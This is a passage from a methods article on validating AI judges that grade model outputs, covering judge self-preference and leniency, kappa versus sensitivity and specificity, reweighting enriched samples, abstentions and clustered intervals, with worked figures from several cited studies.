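Afrasyab's medical study shows how much the choice of judge can matter to one model. The same four models wrote the responses and judged them, so each graded its own work as well as the others'. GPT-5.5 was the only judge in the original run. The percentages are the shares of about 50 responses that each judge flagged for answering confidently despite missing information:

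| Model evaluated | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Three other judges combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second with itself as the only judge, one flagged response ahead of Grok 4.3. It tied for second under Claude Opus 4.8, came third under Grok 4.3 and came last under Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Afrasyab scored each model using only the other three judges, GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% and it fell to third, close to the bottom. Afrasyab presents this as a sensitivity check, not a corrected ranking, because the set of judges then differs for each model.

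Part of the change comes from GPT-5.5's leniency towards every model. GPT-5.5 passed its own responses 16 points more often than the other judges did, and 11 points more often after Afrasyab allowed for its leniency towards other models. With 50 responses, that 11-point gap could be chance. Across all four providers, judges favoured their own company's model (p = 0.04). This is the lowest p-value the test could give, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models.

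The full panel ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, followed by Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and removing any one judge did not change this order. The clinicians rated only 50 of the 200 responses, too few to measure how often each judge was wrong about each model.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports similar instability on MT-Bench, where the top-ranked model varied by judge, with three different models coming first across five judges. A Qwen model tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the judges' consensus ranking. On MindEval, a benchmark with more specific grading criteria, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order.

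Judges from other companies can also make errors that vary with the model. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on riddles that native speakers wrote for 62 national and linguistic communities. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agreed with native speakers on whether answers were correct, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.84. The kappa between native speakers was 0.80, so by the usual standard these judges are as good as people.

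Yet the judges were lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. Google makes Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of the judges, but DeepSeek's judge also accepted those answers, so bias in Google's judge cannot fully explain the leniency. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

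Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20.6% of the riddles wrong and GPT-5.5 got 23.7%, so if the judges scored everything, wrongly accepted answers would raise the models' accuracy only slightly, by about 1.9 and 1.6 points. That would not reverse the real gap of 3.1 points, but it could reverse a gap of a few tenths. Each judge was also too strict, rejecting 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference answer. The benchmark limits both problems by having native speakers score 59% of all responses and using the judges only for answers that neither people nor simple rules had scored.

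Adding more judges does not remove errors that the judges share. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also found that judges tended to disagree with human votes on the same comparisons, and that a majority of five judges did no better than the best single one. As *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* points out, an unchanged judge's error rates can still change between versions of a system, because each release changes the outputs being judged. A falling failure rate may therefore mean that the system has improved, or that its mistakes have become harder for the judge to recognise.

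## What a validation study should report

A validation study should start by reporting how many outputs fall in each of the four cells of the two-by-two table, because readers can use these counts to calculate every statistic for two-way verdicts, from sensitivity to Gwet's AC1. Do and colleagues did not publish the counts for their judges of coding agents, so readers have to use algebra to work out how many runs each judge wrongly flagged.

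Rao and Callison-Burch include the counts in an eleven-point checklist for validating judges, because swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives leaves accuracy, kappa and phi unchanged. They accept precision and recall as a minimum. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of the judge's flags that people support, which is 16 of 112, or 14%, in the running table. These two are a poor substitute for the counts because neither uses the number of items that both the judge and people pass, which a reader needs to calculate specificity or kappa.

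### Figures to calculate from the counts

The study should report the two flag rates next, because a gap between them distorts reported scores. In the running table, the gap is 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 11.1.

The strict-to-lenient ratio of 24 needs its interval, 9 to 90, and the two counts beside it.

Sensitivity is 0.80 (0.56 to 0.94) and specificity is 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92). The Rogan–Gladen correction of scores requires both. Narrowing the interval for sensitivity takes many labels. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points requires about 62 outputs flagged in the reference labels, which means labelling about 3,100 random outputs at a base rate of 2%.

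Kappa is 0.22, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.31 from the standard large-sample formula. Reporting kappa without an interval can badly mislead readers when flags are rare. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, cite a case with two raters and 100 subjects in which changing one verdict lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens if the raters agree on one flag and 99 passes, and one of them then flags a second subject.

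Kowalska and colleagues advise reporting the prevalence index, the bias index, PABAK and the maximum kappa alongside kappa. If the study reports the counts, only the maximum kappa (0.28 here) is worth adding, because the prevalence and bias indices restate the flag rates and PABAK restates raw agreement.

### Where the published advice conflicts

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" that makes kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha, the headline number. Its other steps are to swap the order of the two answers being compared, repeat each test at least three times, use at least two benchmarks, and check highly repeatable judges for a bias toward the first or second answer. The swapping step has no equivalent for a judge that flags or passes single outputs. No step checks how strict the judge is, and kappa cannot show this.

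Erdmann and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. If a trusted reference exists, they recommend sensitivity and specificity instead of kappa, and they also advise against kappa when one category is very rare. In their example, a test that is right on 95% of positive cases and 95% of negative ones has a kappa of 0.14 at a prevalence of 1%. Near that point, one more percentage point of prevalence raises kappa by about 0.12, and one more point of sensitivity by 0.003. Without a trusted reference, they suggest a version of kappa that, with two verdicts, equals PABAK, which rewards a judge that passes everything.

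Cicchetti and Feinstein wanted studies to report positive and negative agreement instead of any single coefficient, but those two figures do not show the direction of the errors either.

Much of the conflict between high agreement and low kappa arises because they measure different things. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines reliability as the ability to distinguish between individuals or objects, and agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical. Kappa is closer to a measure of reliability. Erdmann and colleagues show that it can be written as the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between subjects, and there are few such differences when almost every output is good. Kappa is therefore a reasonable way to compare judges on the same outputs. Flag rates and error counts show whether a judge's flag rate can stand in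 for the human one, which is a question of agreement.

Eight experts drew up the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), a list of 15 items for health research, in 2011. *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods* reprints the list, which leaves the choice of statistic to the researcher and concentrates on how a study was done:

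| | Rao and Callison-Burch | Norman and colleagues | GRRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counts | yes, or precision and recall | no | no specific item |
| Kappa | beside accuracy | headline | researcher's choice |
| Intervals | discussed, but not on the checklist | no | yes |
| Sampling method | no | at least two benchmarks | yes |
| Abstentions and ties | yes | no | no specific item |
| Repeated verdicts | no | at least three runs | state how many |
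| Human raters | assumed reliable | no | number, training and independence |

The checklists written for AI judges leave out most of what GRRAS covers, and GRRAS covers little that is specific to AI judges, so a validation study needs to draw on both.

Rao and Callison-Burch based their checklist partly on an audit of 24 papers. They classed 11 as using graded scores, 7 as comparing pairs of outputs and only 3 as using two-way verdicts. The audit supports their complaint that researchers treat ties, refusals and invalid outputs differently and rarely explain the choice. It gives less support to their rule that a study should report only one of the five correlations that coincide for two-way verdicts, because none of the 24 entries describes a paper that broke that rule.

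### Sampling and reweighting

Erdmann and colleagues argue that kappa must come from a random sample of the population in which people will use the measurement. In their example, a chest examination with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93% has a kappa of 0.50 if 10% of patients have the sign and 0.10 if 1% do, so a study of hospital patients could give a kappa five times that of the general population. They reject the balanced samples that Cicchetti and Feinstein, among others, recommend, as well as samples made up of hard cases. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns of the opposite bias, from choosing only high-quality cases.

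Random sampling is expensive when failures are rare, so evaluators often enrich the sample with outputs that the judge flagged. This is sound if they record the sampling rates and undo them afterwards. Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 outputs in the proportions of the running table. People then label half of its 1,120 flags and a tenth of its 8,880 passes:

| | Joint flags | Strict errors | Lenient errors | Joint passes | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity |
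|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample | 80 | 480 | 4 | 884 | 67% | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Reweighted | 160 | 960 | 40 | 8,840 | 90% | 0.22 | 0.80 |

The second row restores the original figures by multiplying the counts of flagged outputs by 2 and passed outputs by 10. The unweighted sample makes the judge look worse overall but much better at catching failures, because it contains few of the passed outputs, where lenient errors occur. Reweighting adds no evidence about those errors. The estimate of 40 lenient errors rests on 4 cases, and with ordinary counting error in that 4, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 94%.

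Sampling the judge's flagged and unflagged items at different rates distorts kappa, sensitivity and specificity, but it leaves precision unbiased because every flag has the same chance of selection. Adding known failures to the sample distorts kappa and precision, but it leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased, provided that those failures are as hard to recognise as ordinary ones.

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for testing whether AI models that accept text, images, audio and video can be led into giving harmful help. Its judge, GPT-5.2, assigns each response one of five levels, from full compliance with a harmful request to no usable response. A random sample would have been mostly refusals, so the researchers used the judge's labels to select 170 responses, including 50 labelled full compliance. A content filter had stopped the judge from labelling 30 of the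 170.

If full compliance counts as a flag, the published figures for the other 140 responses fit 29 joint flags, 21 strict errors, 2 lenient errors and 88 joint passes, which gives a kappa of 0.61. When Wang and colleagues weighted each group by its real frequency, kappa rose to 0.67 and raw agreement to 98%, but precision stayed at 0.58.

The reported sensitivity of 0.94 comes from the unweighted sample. The reweighted kappa and the precision imply a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a strict-to-lenient ratio between 3 and 4, compared with 10.5 in the sample. The judge is still stricter than the human annotators, but it misses more than the unweighted sensitivity suggests.

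### Intervals from whole prompts

Standard formulas for intervals assume that each output is a separate piece of evidence. Validation samples often contain several outputs for one prompt, or several criteria applied to one output, and a judge that misreads the prompt may get all of them wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend a cluster bootstrap, the kind of resampling that Afrasyab used:

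1. Draw prompts at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep every output and every verdict that belongs to each drawn prompt, as often as the prompt was drawn.
3. Recalculate kappa, the flag rates and the error counts.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

If the sample was enriched, the evaluator draws within each group and applies the weights at step 3.

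The effect depends on how strongly errors cluster. Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the running example came from 100 prompts with ten outputs each, and errors on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, which makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide. The interval for kappa would widen from 0.12–0.31 to roughly 0.06–0.37.

When clusters are small, accounting for them can make little difference to the interval around kappa. Kowalska and colleagues pooled the left and right eyes of their dogs and got a kappa of 0.6, with a cluster-bootstrap interval of 0.33 to 0.79. A formula that treats all 118 eyes as independent gives 0.35 to 0.85, which is no narrower.

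### Abstentions and ties

Some judges may answer "cannot assess". The evaluator can exclude those outputs, count them as one of the two verdicts or keep them as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate kappa in all three ways for one table of 100 items and get 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37.

The gap can be much larger when abstentions fall mainly on one kind of error. Suppose the running judge had answered "cannot assess" on 60 of the 96 good outputs that it wrongly flagged:

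| Abstentions | Outputs counted | Strict errors | Lenient errors | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counted as flags | 1,000 | 96 | 4 | 90.0% | 0.22 |
| left out | 940 | 36 | 4 | 95.7% | 0.43 |
| counted as passes | 1,000 | 36 | 4 | 96.0% | 0.43 |

Leaving out the 6% of outputs on which the judge abstained doubles kappa. A validation study should treat abstentions the way they are treated in use. If an abstention sends the output to a person, the study should exclude that output from kappa and report the share of outputs on which the judge gave a verdict, which Rao and Callison-Burch call coverage. If the evaluation pipeline records abstentions as failures, the study should count them as flags.

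People should also label the outputs on which the judge abstained, in case these are the worst ones. Wang and colleagues did so for the 30 responses that the content filter had blocked. All 30 were refusals or unusable, so none was a case of harmful compliance. Counting them as passes would raise kappa only from 0.61 to 0.63.

A study should report how it handled ties and missing verdicts, and it should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same items. The GRRAS reporting guidelines have no separate item for missing verdicts, but *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a protocol for a review of doctors' assessments, includes missing and indeterminate data in its adapted version of GRRAS.

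### Agreement between people

The human-to-human figures show how much disagreement a new person would have produced. A study should therefore compute them on the same outputs as the judge's figures and report them in the same form, with counts and flag rates for each person.

The choice of boundary also affects how the judge compares with a person. In *MUSE*, when only full compliance counted as a flag, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.56, and the judge agreed with the human labels at 0.61. When partial compliance also counted, the people reached 0.69 and the judge 0.57, so the judge looks as good as a person under the first boundary and worse under the second. Wang and colleagues caution against ranking the first pair, because the human figure comes from 50 responses and the judge's from 140. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who may share an understanding of the categories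 that outside raters would lack.

### Locating a systematic error

An evaluator's bias towards strictness may come from one criterion or one type of output. Researchers can find the source by splitting the disagreements into these groups and counting the strict and lenient errors in each. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, contains enough detail to do this.

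Language models wrote bibliographic entries, and fixed rules settled 93.6% of the fields. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite labelled the rest as partly correct, substituted from another source or fabricated. A human annotator then labelled 521 of the fields Gemini had judged. If "partly correct" counts as a pass and the other two labels as flags, Gemini was too strict on 60 fields and too lenient on 13.

| Fields included | Number | Disagreements on the exact label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
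|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 521 | 102 | 80.4% | 0.67 |
| without entry type | 482 | 65 | 86.5% | 0.77 |
| without entry type and DOI | 406 | 36 | 91.1% | 0.84 |

The entry type field records whether a work is, for example, a journal article or a conference paper. The published figures are consistent with the annotator labelling all 39 mismatched types partly correct and the judge labelling 37 of them fabricated. Without this field, the judge made 23 errors that were too strict and 13 that were too lenient, a difference that could be due to chance (exact p about 0.13). Most of the judge's strictness therefore comes from this one field, where it applied a different rule from the annotator's.

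This is a legitimate diagnosis because the rule can be stated in one sentence, covers nearly every case in the field, and can be used to repair the judge's instructions. If the judge had followed the annotator's rule on entry types, kappa for all 521 fields would have been 0.78. An evaluator who makes such a repair needs to test it on new items, because the old ones were used to devise it.

The case for removing the DOI, a work's permanent identifier, is weaker. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the 29 DOI disagreements to preprints, saying the judge called a preprint's DOI a substitution while the annotator accepted it as another version of the same work. But the full table has only 16 fields, of any kind, that the judge called substituted and the annotator called partly correct. Preprints can therefore explain at most 16 of the 29 disagreements, and removing every DOI also removes at least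 13 that have some other cause.

Excluding groups makes the judge look better than it is if the evaluator chose them because agreement was low, or if the judge still scores them. Both apply here to some degree. Entry type and DOI have the lowest agreement of any fields, and the judge's labels for them still count in the benchmark's breakdown of errors. The headline figure should therefore be 0.67, which the study does report first, and 0.77 and 0.84 should be used to explain it.

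The study also reports that replacing the judge's labels with human ones in the sample changes overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. This is weak reassurance, because the judge labeled only fields that had failed an exact match, and neither it nor the annotator could mark a field as correct. The judge's strictness does matter for the fabrication rate, since it labeled 158 of the 521 fields as fabricated, compared with the annotator's 112.

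Kappa by field is a poor guide to where errors are. The judge and the annotator disagreed on 5 of 157 titles and 12 of 65 page ranges, yet kappa is lower for titles (0.54) than for page ranges (0.67) because nearly all titles were partly correct. The unweighted average of the nine fields' kappas is 0.55, while kappa for the pooled fields is 0.67, so a study with several criteria has to specify which it reports.

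*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* advises settling basic questions of method and statistical analysis before collecting data. For a judge, that includes deciding which groups to examine and how to treat abstentions.

### A model report

To complete the running example, suppose that its 1,000 outputs were a random sample, each from a different prompt, and that a second person also labelled all of them. A report could then read:

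> The judge and the human reference labelled the same 1,000 outputs, a random sample with one output per prompt. The judge never abstained. Both flagged 16 outputs and both passed 884. The judge flagged 96 outputs that the reference passed (strict errors) and passed 4 that the reference flagged (lenient errors), a ratio of 24 (95% interval 9 to 90). It flagged 11.2% of outputs and the reference flagged 2.0%, a difference of 9.2 points (7.3 to 11.1). Sensitivity was 0.80 (0.56 to 0.94) and specificity 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92). Raw agreement was 90.0% and kappa 0.22 (0.12 to 0.31). A second annotator, who had not seen the other verdicts, flagged 24 outputs, 15 of which the reference also flagged, giving a kappa of 0.67 with the reference (0.51 to 0.84). The judge flags far more often than either person, so its flag rate is not an estimate of the failure rate. It can select outputs for human review,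 but only about one in seven of those outputs will be a failure, and about one failure in five will be missed.
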